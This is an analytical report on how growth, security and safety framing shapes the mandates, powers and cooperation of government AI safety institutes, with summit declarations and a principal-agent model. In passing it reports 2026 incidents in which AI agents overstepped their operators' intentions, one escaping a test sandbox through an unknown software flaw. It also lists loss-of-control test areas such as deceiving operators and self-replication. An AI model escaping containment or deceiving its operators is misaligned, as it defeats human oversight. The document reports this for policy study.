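# How Framing AI Policy Around Growth or Safety Changes What State AI Safety Institutes Can Do

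## What AI safety institutes are and the purposes governments give them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. The United Kingdom and the United States set up the first two in November 2023. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, India and Australia followed over the next two years, and the European Union created an AI Office that does similar testing but also enforces a law. The institutes mostly study frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, and usually depend on the developers for access.

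Ministers have changed how they explain why AI safety institutes exist. In 2023 they talked mainly about preventing harm. By 2026 they talked much more about hostile threats, jobs, investment and keeping up with other countries. This is clearly a change in the institutes' frame, meaning the problem and purpose a government states when it presents a policy. It is much less clear whether the change affected what the institutes can do or only the speeches about them.

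### How Britain and the United States founded theirs

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the British institute to a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of three AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Sunak later recalled them telling him that AI was improving faster and faster, and that it would affect the state, the labour market and national security. He said the speed surprised even them. The institute's founding paper, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI.

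Much of the organisation already existed as a taskforce on frontier AI, which ministers had announced in April 2023 to research the safety of advanced models, find new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter from the technology secretary to a House of Lords committee, reports that Sunak announced on 26 October that an institute would follow, and that the government published the institute's functions on 2 November. Only the safety research moved into the institute. The other two jobs stayed with policy officials in the same department, so from the start Britain had separate teams for testing AI and for promoting it, under one minister.

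President Biden signed an executive order on AI at the end of October 2023, and the White House then announced an American AI safety institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), according to *National Institutions for AI Safety*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. It has no enforcement role, and neither did the new institute when it started.

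Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The words "Super Intelligence" follow a September 2026 presidential order telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes.

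### What an institute does

Testing is the core of the work. Researchers try to find out what a model could do for a capable and ill-meaning user, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when left to act alone. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out four areas for the first British tests:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cyber-crime or with chemical and biological weapons
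- effects on society, among them manipulation, bias and damage to democracy, which researchers would study partly from data gathered after release
- the strength of safeguards, which testers would attack both as whole systems and component by component
- loss of control, meaning abilities such as deceiving human operators, self-replication, or adapting when people try to intervene.

AISI does much of this testing before models are released to the public. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, and other governments asked to learn from the exercise (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). That June, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with early access to both Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*,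 2026). Repeating such tests on successive models also reveals trends. In a statement to Parliament, the UK's AI minister cited AISI's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024 (Narayan, *Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The newest models were well ahead of that trend.

Institutes run other tests after a model's release because nobody asked them to test it beforehand. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 as an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its files, and the American centre then assessed it. NIST lists that assessment on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, alongside research on how models cheat in evaluations.

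Institutes also write guidance. NIST has issued advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, and it is taking comments until February 2027 on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it funds outside researchers through grants and briefs policymakers in Britain and allied countries. It can also address ministers directly. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, and Downing Street published the letter the next day (AI Security Institute, 2026).

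Testing has its own risks. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each reported incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision, did things their operators had not intended. In one case, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. AISI had deliberately given its own agents internet access. Narayan told Parliament that the institute had stopped all relevant activity, investigated and published the results, and was now restricting internet access more tightly and monitoring its tests in real time.

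### What it usually cannot do

The British institute's founding paper states that the institute "is not a regulator" and would have no responsibility for release decisions. Its evaluations were not meant as pass/fail tests. The department also conceded that an evaluation might miss the limits of a model's abilities and could not guarantee that safeguards work. So a body of this kind cannot license a model, fine a company or block a launch. Its influence depends on how much attention ministers and companies choose to give its findings.

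A developer can also refuse to share a model. In September 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. The American centre likewise works through voluntary agreements and helps industry write voluntary standards. In May 2025 Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said he wanted companies to have a place where someone would check a model, but added that "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

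In October 2025, a written question in the UK House of Lords raised the possibility of giving AISI binding regulatory functions (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). Another, in January 2026, concerned what the government could do to delay or prohibit a model that AISI thought might seriously help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ministers opened both replies by expressing optimism about what AI would do for British people. The tone had hardened by October 2026, when the minister promised in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026) to "legislate wherever necessary", though that promise is not yet a statute.

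The EU AI Office is the exception. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, acting through the Office, can demand documents from the makers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Jurisdiction | Name at founding | Founded | Parent body at founding | Legal basis |
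|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Safety Institute (now AI Security Institute) | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (now Cabinet Office) | Ministerial decision |
| US | US AI Safety Institute (now CAISSI) | November 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce (unchanged) | Executive decision; bill before Congress in June 2026 |
| EU | European AI Office (a regulator) | January 2024 | European Commission | Commission decision, then the AI Act |
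| Japan | AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Government designation |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision, then the AI Basic Act |
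| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | January 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Government programme |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Government decision |

Most of these bodies exist because a minister or official decided to create them, and another minister can change that decision. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the British institute in February 2025 with a written statement to Parliament. In July 2026 the prime minister moved it to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government, in a reorganisation described in *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026). In Washington, the House Science Committee approved a bill in June 2026 to put the American centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House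 Science* (2026) reported. The centre is formally part of the Commerce Department, but in November 2026 the Associated Press reported that its staff were also answering informally to a White House office, in a story carried by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026).

### Safety, security and growth

Under a safety frame, governments present AI policy as preventing harm in general. The British founding paper defined AI safety as "the understanding, prevention, and mitigation of harms from AI", including both accidental and deliberate harms, whether physical, psychological, social or economic.

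A security frame is narrower and presents AI policy as defence against hostile use. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, which announced the institute's new name in February 2025, tied the name to "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It explicitly excluded bias and freedom of speech from the institute's focus. In 2023 the department had used "AI security" to mean protecting AI systems from attackers, but by 2025 ministers mostly meant protecting people from attackers who use AI.

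Governments that frame AI policy around growth treat AI as a source of jobs and investment. When the Cabinet Office took over AI strategy in July 2026, it said the aim was to unlock opportunities for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation".

Real cases do not always fit neatly into either safety or security. The agents that overstepped their limits in the summer of 2026 were doing tasks their operators had set in test and development environments, and no hostile user was involved. In the vocabulary of 2023, this was a safety problem because it involved accidental harm and possible loss of control. Narayan nonetheless spoke of "new security challenges". This suggests that ministers who prefer the security frame can fit much of the older safety agenda inside it when events push them to.

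Officials have usually offered security and growth together, so it is too simple to say that safety has lost out to growth. The title of the British announcement of February 2025 mentions both. In its June 2025 *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, the U.S. Department of Commerce justified the new American centre by "economic and national security". It told the centre to test for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and also to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. A year later President Trump signed an order titled *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). A ministerial answer of March 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), described AISI as working with the national security community so that AI delivers on its potential for UK growth.

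*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, October 2026) contains the most developed version of the argument that funding AI testing supports growth. The British finance ministry reasoned that the economic gains from AI depend on infrastructure, public services and businesses that can withstand cyber and biological threats, and that such protection gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

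The 2023 founding paper already linked safety to growth, arguing that safer AI would "pave the way for increased adoption" in Britain. In 2025 growth moved from a side benefit to the headline, and the harms in view narrowed towards those with a security angle. Some of the people involved deny that much changed. Kyle said in February 2025 that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security "from the start". That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 list of tests, in which effects on society, including bias, made up one of the four areas. Hogarth's claim is more plausible for the other three, all of which a security institute could keep. Talk of safety has also continued, and in the October 2026 speech Narayan called the safety of the British public a "non-negotiable priority".

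### Where a frame could make a difference

These shifts affect an institute's mandate, testing authority, budget and survival. The mandate is the set of tasks a government officially gives the institute, and a minister who redefines the problem can drop a line of research without closing anything. Testing authority is the legal or practical ability to examine a model, demand data about it, publish the findings and act on them. A finance ministry may pay more readily for an institute that promises growth, and may then expect it to be useful to industry. Survival means outlasting the government that founded the institute, which the British and American institutes have both done so far, under new names.

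It is difficult to separate the effect of framing from the effect of events. In October 2026 the Treasury promised AISI extra money and explained it partly as a way to unlock growth. But the promise followed a summer in which AI agents had escaped their test environments, and a government using the safety language of 2023 might well have promised the money too.

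## How the description of a policy problem reaches the agency that handles it

When a minister starts describing AI as a source of growth, the description changes an AI safety institute's work only by affecting other decisions: who gets a say, which department runs the institute, what it must report, and what earns it money and approval. Those decisions then change how its staff divide their time. Political scientists and economists have studied each of these links, mostly in American agencies and long before AI safety institutes existed.

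### Who takes part, and where the agency sits

In 1993, the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones gave an influential account of the first link. They used "policy image" for the way people understand and discuss a policy, and "venue" for an institution with the authority to make decisions about it. While an issue looks technical and dull, a small group of specialists can settle it quietly in one venue. If someone manages to redescribe it as a major political question, or as relevant to another institution's work, new people claim a role and the specialists lose control.

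When ministers describe advanced AI as a matter of biological weapons and cyber-attacks, intelligence and defence officials have an obvious claim to take part. The finance ministry and the firms that build data centres have that claim if ministers describe AI as a source of investment. A researcher on algorithmic bias has a weak claim under either description. AI companies take part whatever the description, because they hold the models. *Delegation and Lobbying* (O'Halloran, 2025) reviews theories in which organised interests influence policy through contributions, information and advocacy. Information is an especially strong means of influence for a company that can decide whether an institute sees its model.

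The participants then bargain over where the agency sits and how closely politicians control it. Terry Moe, a political scientist, wrote in 1989 that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective", which the study notes in Wikisum's *Moe* quote as the work's main point. On Moe's account, an interest group that wins a new agency worries that its opponents will hold power later, so it asks for detailed legislation, professional staff and a safe location in government, even where these make the agency clumsy. The opponents usually have enough influence to win concessions that stop the agency working well, such as political appointees, rights of appeal, and a duty to justify decisions with "objective" assessments of their consequences. Presidents, who want control, add another layer of structure. A duty to assess economic effects can therefore look like good practice and still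 give an agency's opponents grounds for delay.

Moe returned to the argument in *Power and Political Institutions* (2005), which disputes the view that institutions exist because they benefit everyone involved. People who dislike a deal in a market can walk away, but the losers in a democratic vote can't escape the result without leaving the country, so the winners can impose an agency designed in their own favour. If Moe is right, the official description of a problem reflects who won and may have little effect of its own.

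Howell and Lewis (2002) found that presidents often create agencies themselves when they cannot persuade Congress to do so. Most governments founded their AI safety institutes in a similar way, by executive or ministerial decision, which is quick but leaves out the legislation Moe expected a worried founder to demand. How much founders worry also varies. Rui de Figueiredo's *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* treats electoral uncertainty as something that varies, and derives conditions under which reciprocity between rivals keeps policy stable even though power changes hands.

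### What earns an agency credit

Once an agency has been placed within government, its staff have to decide which of its goals to prioritize. The legal scholar Eric Biber points out in *Too Many Things to Do* (2009) that every American federal agency has several goals, some of which conflict. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, must keep unsafe drugs off the market, which takes time, but must also get good drugs to patients quickly.

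Biber predicts that agencies will do too little on goals that are hard to measure and that interfere with more measurable ones. This can happen even when an agency's staff want exactly what the legislature wants and industry has no hold over them. If the legislature can't be sure of that, it has to judge the agency by results it can see, which gives the agency a reason to produce those results.

Politicians have fairly blunt ways to reward or punish agencies. Congress can hold an unpleasant hearing, change an agency's budget, or widen or narrow its responsibilities. The president can block an agency's plans or remove its political appointees. All of this takes time, which politicians were trying to save when they handed the task to the agency.

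Ministers can measure growth by counting investment pledges, jobs and new company offices, but harm that never happened is much harder to count. Some safety risks are also easier to measure than others. AISI can give ministers a single growth rate for models' cyber abilities, but no comparable number exists for the effect of AI on democracy. The British agenda may therefore have narrowed towards cyber and weapons risks partly because of what testers could measure, as well as because of the word "security".

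### A model with two tasks

The economic theory behind Biber's prediction comes from *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom 1991). Its opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and writing so they could drill the basic skills on the test. In the paper's model both can happen, because pay affects how people divide their attention between tasks as well as how hard they work.

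A stripped-down version with two tasks, leaving out the measurement errors and attitudes to risk in the original, shows how this could apply to an AI safety institute. The agency chooses an amount of safety work, s, and an amount of growth work, g, to make the following as large as possible:

a·s + b·g − (s² + g² + 2·k·s·g)/2

Here a and b are the rewards for a unit of safety work and a unit of growth work. A reward can be money, praise, freedom from interference, or the staff's own satisfaction. The part after the minus sign is the burden of the work, which rises faster as the agency does more. The number k, between −1 and 1, describes how the tasks affect each other. A positive k means they compete, so doing more of one makes the other more burdensome, and a negative k means they support each other.

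The agency should add safety work until the next unit costs as much as it earns, which happens when s + k·g = a. The same reasoning for growth work gives g + k·s = b. Solving the two equations together gives:

s = (a − k·b)/(1 − k²)

g = (b − k·a)/(1 − k²)

These formulas hold as long as neither answer is negative. When one would be, the agency does none of that task and concentrates on the other. With the safety reward fixed at a = 1, the results are:

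| Growth reward (b) | Tasks compete (k = 0.5): safety work | Tasks compete: growth work | Tasks support each other (k = −0.5): safety work | Tasks support each other: growth work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 1.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2.67 | 3.33 |

When the tasks compete, a growth reward of 0.5 or less does not affect safety work, because it is too small to make growth work worthwhile. As the growth reward rises further, safety work falls from 1 to 0.67 and then 0.33, even though the reward for safety stays the same. At a growth reward of 2, safety work stops. When the tasks support each other, a growth reward of 1 raises safety work to 2. Whether pairing safety with growth harms safety work therefore depends on k, which describes how the two tasks interact. If k is zero, the pairing has no effect on safety work.

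Ministers could restore safety work to its original level by raising the reward for it too. With k = 0.5 and a growth reward of 1, the safety reward would have to rise from 1 to 1.25. This is hard to do if ministers cannot measure safety work. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the remaining way to encourage it is then to reward the measurable growth work less. It can even be best to penalise growth work. With k = 0.5, that happens when a further unit of growth work is worth less than half as much to the public as a further unit of safety work.

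They also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. Britain's 2023 decision to keep AI promotion out of the new institute was a step of this kind.

### What the model leaves out

The value of k is the most important number in the model and the hardest to know. People can disagree about whether k is even positive for the same agency. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2012) describes a 2010 congressional hearing on whether the Federal Reserve should go on supervising banks while it set monetary policy. Ben Bernanke, its chair, and Paul Volcker, a former chair, stressed its expertise, and defenders of the arrangement argued that direct contact with banks gave it useful data for setting policy. Critics feared that it might set monetary policy to protect struggling banks and so hide its own mistakes as a supervisor. The defenders' argument implies that k is negative,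 and the critics' argument implies that it is positive.

The extent to which safety and growth goals conflict probably differs across an AI safety institute's tasks. Research on making AI systems harder to hack could help both the public and the companies that sell those systems. The goals seem to conflict much more when an institute publishes a serious flaw in a domestic company's best model while a minister is courting investors for that company.

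The model also leaves out budgets and legal powers. If a promise of growth persuaded a finance ministry to double an institute's staff, safety work might increase even if the tasks compete, because there would be more people to do it. And without the legal power to require access, an institute could put all its effort into safety and still not get to see an AI model whose developer refuses to share it.

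The model assumes that an agency has one master who sets its rewards, but real agencies answer to ministers, legislators and the public at once. Biber openly makes the same simplification. Staff also have their own ideas of what the job is. Biber argues that professional training and habit often keep an agency attached to its old mission, which suggests that a new frame might take years to affect daily work, if it does at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom thought their model was best suited to pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year.

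Carrigan offers some evidence on how agencies with mixed duties perform, using the grades a White House programme gave federal programmes between 2002 and 2008. Of 144 agencies, 38 combined regulation with another major function. They scored 47.9 on average for meeting their goals, against 56.9 for the rest. The gap was about 9.5 points after Carrigan allowed for agencies' funding and political leanings.

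These mixed agencies had almost the same average scores for regulatory and other programmes, 49.0 and 48.2, so the averages don't show that they neglected one goal in favour of the other. This is consistent with the two-task model, in which an agency with competing, equally rewarded tasks does 0.67 of each, compared with 1 if it had only one. The averages could also hide some agencies that neglected regulation and others that favoured it. Carrigan considers another explanation, that staff with mixed duties are less sure what they are supposed to achieve. In the mixed agencies, 29% of staff strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals, compared with 32% elsewhere, a small difference.

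These results warrant some caution because George W. Bush's White House did the grading, and agencies with a more conservative reputation received noticeably higher scores. The study also compares different agencies rather than following the same ones before and after their duties changed. Carrigan does not conclude that governments should always separate functions. Where tasks need close coordination, a combined agency can do better than two separate ones. Agencies told both to promote an industry and to police it are a harder case and have a long history.

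### Giving an old agency a new duty

New concerns often reach an existing agency as a secondary mandate, a duty that legislators add to its main job. American law, for instance, requires every federal agency to consider the environmental effects of what it does. In Biber's summary, *Public Agencies As Lobbyists* (J.R. DeShazo and Jody Freeman, 2005) proposes making such duties count by having other agencies take part in the main agency's decisions and speak up for goals it might ignore. These agencies' comments have little or no legal force, so they have to rely on persuasion and political pressure.

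Biber contrasts this with giving the outside agency the power to block decisions. The White House budget office can do so when it reviews new regulations, and the wildlife service has a similar role when a federal project threatens an endangered species. This puts more pressure on the main agency, but somebody has to enforce that power. Budget office review uses up the president's time, and wildlife service review can lead to expensive lawsuits. An AI safety institute that advises other departments is close to DeShazo and Freeman's lobbyist. It can tell them that a model is dangerous, but they can usually ignore the warning.

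Hydropower dams are an unusually good test of a secondary mandate. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission licenses dams in the United States that the federal government doesn't own. It must weigh a dam's environmental effects equally with its economic benefits (Handler, *Savior, Villain, or Victim*). Fish and wildlife agencies send it recommendations each time a dam needs a new licence.

*Testing theories of agency behavior* (Moore, Maclin and Kershner, 2001) analysed what the commission did with 933 of these recommendations, covering 72 dams that it relicensed between 1980 and 1996. The Electric Consumers Protection Act of 1986 changed its decisions substantially, while the arrival of the Clinton administration in 1993 had a mixed effect. Both events also changed how many recommendations the wildlife agencies made for each dam. Here, a change in the law affected decisions more clearly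 than a change of president did. If the same is true of AI, a growth frame would matter most once it became part of an institute's formal duties.

### Other explanations for the same changes

When an institute's work changes after its ministers start talking about growth, the talk may have caused the change, but other explanations are possible.

A policy's framing may follow from decisions ministers have already made. A government might decide to drop research on bias to please an ally, then choose a name for its institute that makes the decision sound natural. The institute's dated research plans, job advertisements and contracts with outside researchers would help test this explanation. If AISI wound down its work on societal effects before it was renamed in February 2025, the new name reflected an earlier choice. If the work continued until then and managers afterwards cited the name as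 their reason for stopping, the framing probably influenced the decision. The dates would not settle every case, because a minister can decide on a new name and a new agenda at the same meeting.

A useful test would be a case in which the words changed for an unrelated reason. The American order to say "superintelligence" comes fairly close, because it covered federal agencies in general and did not stem from a judgement about what the American centre should test. If the centre's tests stay much the same, that would suggest that vocabulary alone has little effect. It would be weaker evidence about frames, which also involve a purpose.

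Changes of government could also explain changes in the institutes' work. Both renamings in 2025 came within months of one: Labour replaced the Conservatives in Britain in July 2024, and Trump returned to office in January 2025. In both countries the new government brought new priorities, ministers and industry allies as well as new language, and any of these could have changed the institute's work. The best comparisons would be countries where the same party stayed in power. The Liberals governed Canada when it founded its institute and remained in office after the 2025 election, and the People's Action Party has governed Singapore throughout. If official language in those countries also moved towards growth, a change of party can't be the explanation.

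Shocks can also change policy. Baumgartner and Jones associated dramatic policy changes with surges of attention, and the political scientist John Kingdon described short "windows of opportunity" in which governments make decisions they had put off for years. Carrigan notes that policymakers reorganised the responsible regulators after the financial crisis, the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. About a month after the oil spill began, the US Department of the Interior was already breaking up its offshore drilling agency. In AI testing, the closest equivalent is the series of incidents in the summer of 2026.

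But governments have to interpret shocks too. British ministers called those incidents a security problem. Another government might have called them an engineering failure and sent them to a standards body. Comparing how several governments responded to the same event could test whether the event or the frame mattered more. If countries with different frames took similar steps, the event mattered more. If a country that talked about security gave the work to its intelligence services and one that talked about growth wrote guidance for businesses, the frames may have shaped the response. The test would work only if the frames came before the event.

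The small number of countries makes all of this difficult. Even three yes-or-no questions about each country (whether its frame changed, whether the governing party changed and whether a shock hit) have eight possible combinations of answers, and there are only about nine governments to spread across them. The changes also tend to happen together. Britain and the United States each had a change of governing party, a new name for the institute and a new emphasis on security within about a year. The nine institutes also provide fewer than nine independent cases, because governments copy one another, the same few companies supply most of the models they test, and news of a dangerous model reaches every capital at once.

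The dam study avoided much of this problem because it had hundreds of decisions by one agency, made before and after each event. Researchers could try something similar with an AI safety institute by listing all its evaluations, grants and guidance by date and subject, then looking for abrupt changes over time. But they would see only the work the institute chose or was allowed to publish, and a new frame might also change what gets published.

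## How AI summit declarations moved from risk to growth, and what that did to cooperation between institutes

Governments have held four international AI summits since 2023, and each ended with a written declaration. Many of the same governments signed these declarations, so comparing them shows when the official language changed. The institutes worked together over the same three years, so a reader can also check whether their cooperation changed when the language did.

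### The four summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental. They promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, write risk-based policies at home and develop tools for safety testing. Britain and the United States were only just announcing their safety institutes, so the signatories made no specific requests of such bodies, but they agreed to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.

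At Bletchley, a smaller group backed a separate statement on testing, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), about bringing governments and AI developers together. The group consisted of the leaders of ten countries and the EU, and of companies including Google, Meta and OpenAI. China was not part of it.

The same ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration at the second summit, which South Korea and Britain hosted in May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", backed the creation or expansion of AI safety institutes, and promised to encourage cooperation between them. China, India and Kenya had signed at Bletchley but not here, though this doesn't mean they refused, because the text came from a leaders' session of those eleven participants.

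France hosted the third summit in February 2025, with India as co-chair. The priorities in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) were wider access to AI, openness, innovation, jobs, the environment and international governance. The signatories praised the first two summits for their work on safety but didn't mention the institutes. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) lists 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission.

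The United States and Britain did not sign the summit statement. The US gave no immediate reason, Reuters reported, but Vice-President JD Vance told the summit he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. A spokesperson for the British prime minister said Britain would only sign up to initiatives in its national interest. The British government later complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did too little on national security, so its objection was partly that the statement was too weak on one kind of risk. Britain renamed its own institute around security a few days after the summit.

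India hosted the fourth summit, the first in the Global South, in New Delhi in February 2026. It came with $200 billion in investment pledges, according to *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026). Early reports put the number of endorsements at 88, but the list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the declaration has 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The list includes the United States, Britain, China and Russia, but not Nigeria and South Africa, which had signed in Paris. The ministry gives no reasons for their absence.

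The New Delhi signatories mostly "take note" of schemes that others can join, such as a charter on spreading AI resources and a shared collection of tools and benchmarks for trustworthy AI. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the declaration. The signatories also noted an "International Network of AI for Science Institutions", which is meant to help scientists use AI and is separate from the network of safety institutes. The declaration contains no request to the safety institutes. AI companies made their own voluntary commitments at the summit on usage data and jobs, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026).

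Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, with the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity, and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Safety is back in the official description, listed second. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to lead the preparations. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and says that sponsors will not influence the agenda, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The United Arab Emirates will host the following summit in 2028, Swissinfo (2026) reported.

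### What the words show

The word count below gives a rough measure of how the declarations changed. It excludes titles, headings, footnotes and lists of signatories. Safety terms are all words beginning with "safe", "risk" or "harm", including in names such as "AI Safety Summit". Growth terms are words for growth, jobs and innovation, plus "development" and related words where they refer to countries or economies, so the count includes the Sustainable Development Goals but not "AI development" or the name of the OECD.

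| Declaration | Words | Safety terms | Per 1,000 words | Growth terms | Per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 1,135 | 37 | 32.6 | 9 | 7.9 |
| Seoul, 2024 | 682 | 17 | 24.9 | 7 | 10.3 |
| Paris, 2025 | 796 | 7 | 8.8 | 9 | 11.3 |
| New Delhi, 2026 | 891 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 7.9 |

Safety terms became less frequent at each summit and had disappeared by New Delhi. The rate of growth terms barely changed and was the same in New Delhi as at Bletchley. The small rise in between means little, because one extra word in the Seoul text adds about 1.5 per 1,000 words.

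Governments stopped writing about risk in the summit declarations, but they had been writing about growth from the start, so the usual summary that the summits moved from risk to growth is only half right. In New Delhi they wrote more about access. The New Delhi text uses "access" or "accessible" seven times. The Bletchley and Paris texts each use "accessibility" once, and Seoul's uses none of these words.

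The count misses "secure", "robust" and "trustworthy", although the New Delhi text has a section on "Secure and Trusted AI" whose signatories wanted a deeper understanding of "potential security aspects". It also treats a term in a passing compliment the same as one in a promise. Four of the seven safety terms in the Paris text come from one paragraph, most of which praises earlier summits. The count leaves out the Seoul annex on safety science, which would have raised that summit's figure. It also can't show why drafters removed a phrase or whether any government acted on the words that remained.

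### The case for putting access on the agenda

India presented access to AI as a goal in itself. Its motto for the summit was "Welfare for all, Happiness of all", and the declaration's opening links AI's promise to sharing its benefits with all of humanity. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) describes India as leading a call for "AI for All", based on equity, access and global cooperation.

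The declaration's argument begins with infrastructure, because countries need reliable computing and affordable connections before they can use AI. They also need access to AI resources before they can develop systems for their own citizens. Most governments have no frontier developer to supervise. At a summit devoted only to the dangers of frontier models, they would be helping to manage a technology that they mostly can't build and many of their people can't afford. The number of endorsements suggests that the declaration's argument appealed to governments, although a text made up of voluntary schemes is also easy to sign.

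Access also matters for safety, because evaluators need computing power and models they can test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI talent has adequate computing resources. It also cites research showing that models produce more harmful content in languages with little training data. These failures are likely to go unnoticed if nobody who speaks the language can test the model in it.

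One difficulty with the Indian position is that access did not have to displace risk. The Bletchley declaration, which had the most safety terms of the four, already covered developing countries, the digital divide and sustainable growth.

The other comes from researchers who share India's concern. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African AI evaluation projects and found that designing a test was not enough to make its designers independent. Where Africans controlled the design but outsiders controlled the computing, independence was always partial. Only two projects rated high on independence, Sunbird AI in Uganda and SAfriSenti in South Africa, and both controlled their design and computing. The researchers concede that their definition of independence partly builds in this link, and the sample is small. Still, free credits expire and coordinated projects end. A country relying on the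 New Delhi schemes would also depend on outsiders, since the signatories did not promise to keep the schemes going.

Switzerland seems likely to keep the subject on the agenda. According to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026), Albert Rösti, the minister responsible, said in July 2026 that developing countries' participation in AI would be one of the questions Switzerland would press in Geneva.

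### The network of institutes

The institutes' formal cooperation dates from the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), an annex to the Seoul declaration. In it, the declaration's eleven participants announced an "ambition to develop an international network". They suggested that its members might share information about models' capabilities and risks, monitor harms and safety incidents, and create tests together.

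The International Network of AI Safety Institutes began on 21 November 2024 in San Francisco, with institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. According to its *Mission Statement* (2024), members aimed to help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and to "minimize harm". They chose four areas of work: research, testing, guidance, and including countries at all levels of development. They qualified each with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could do very little without breaking a promise.

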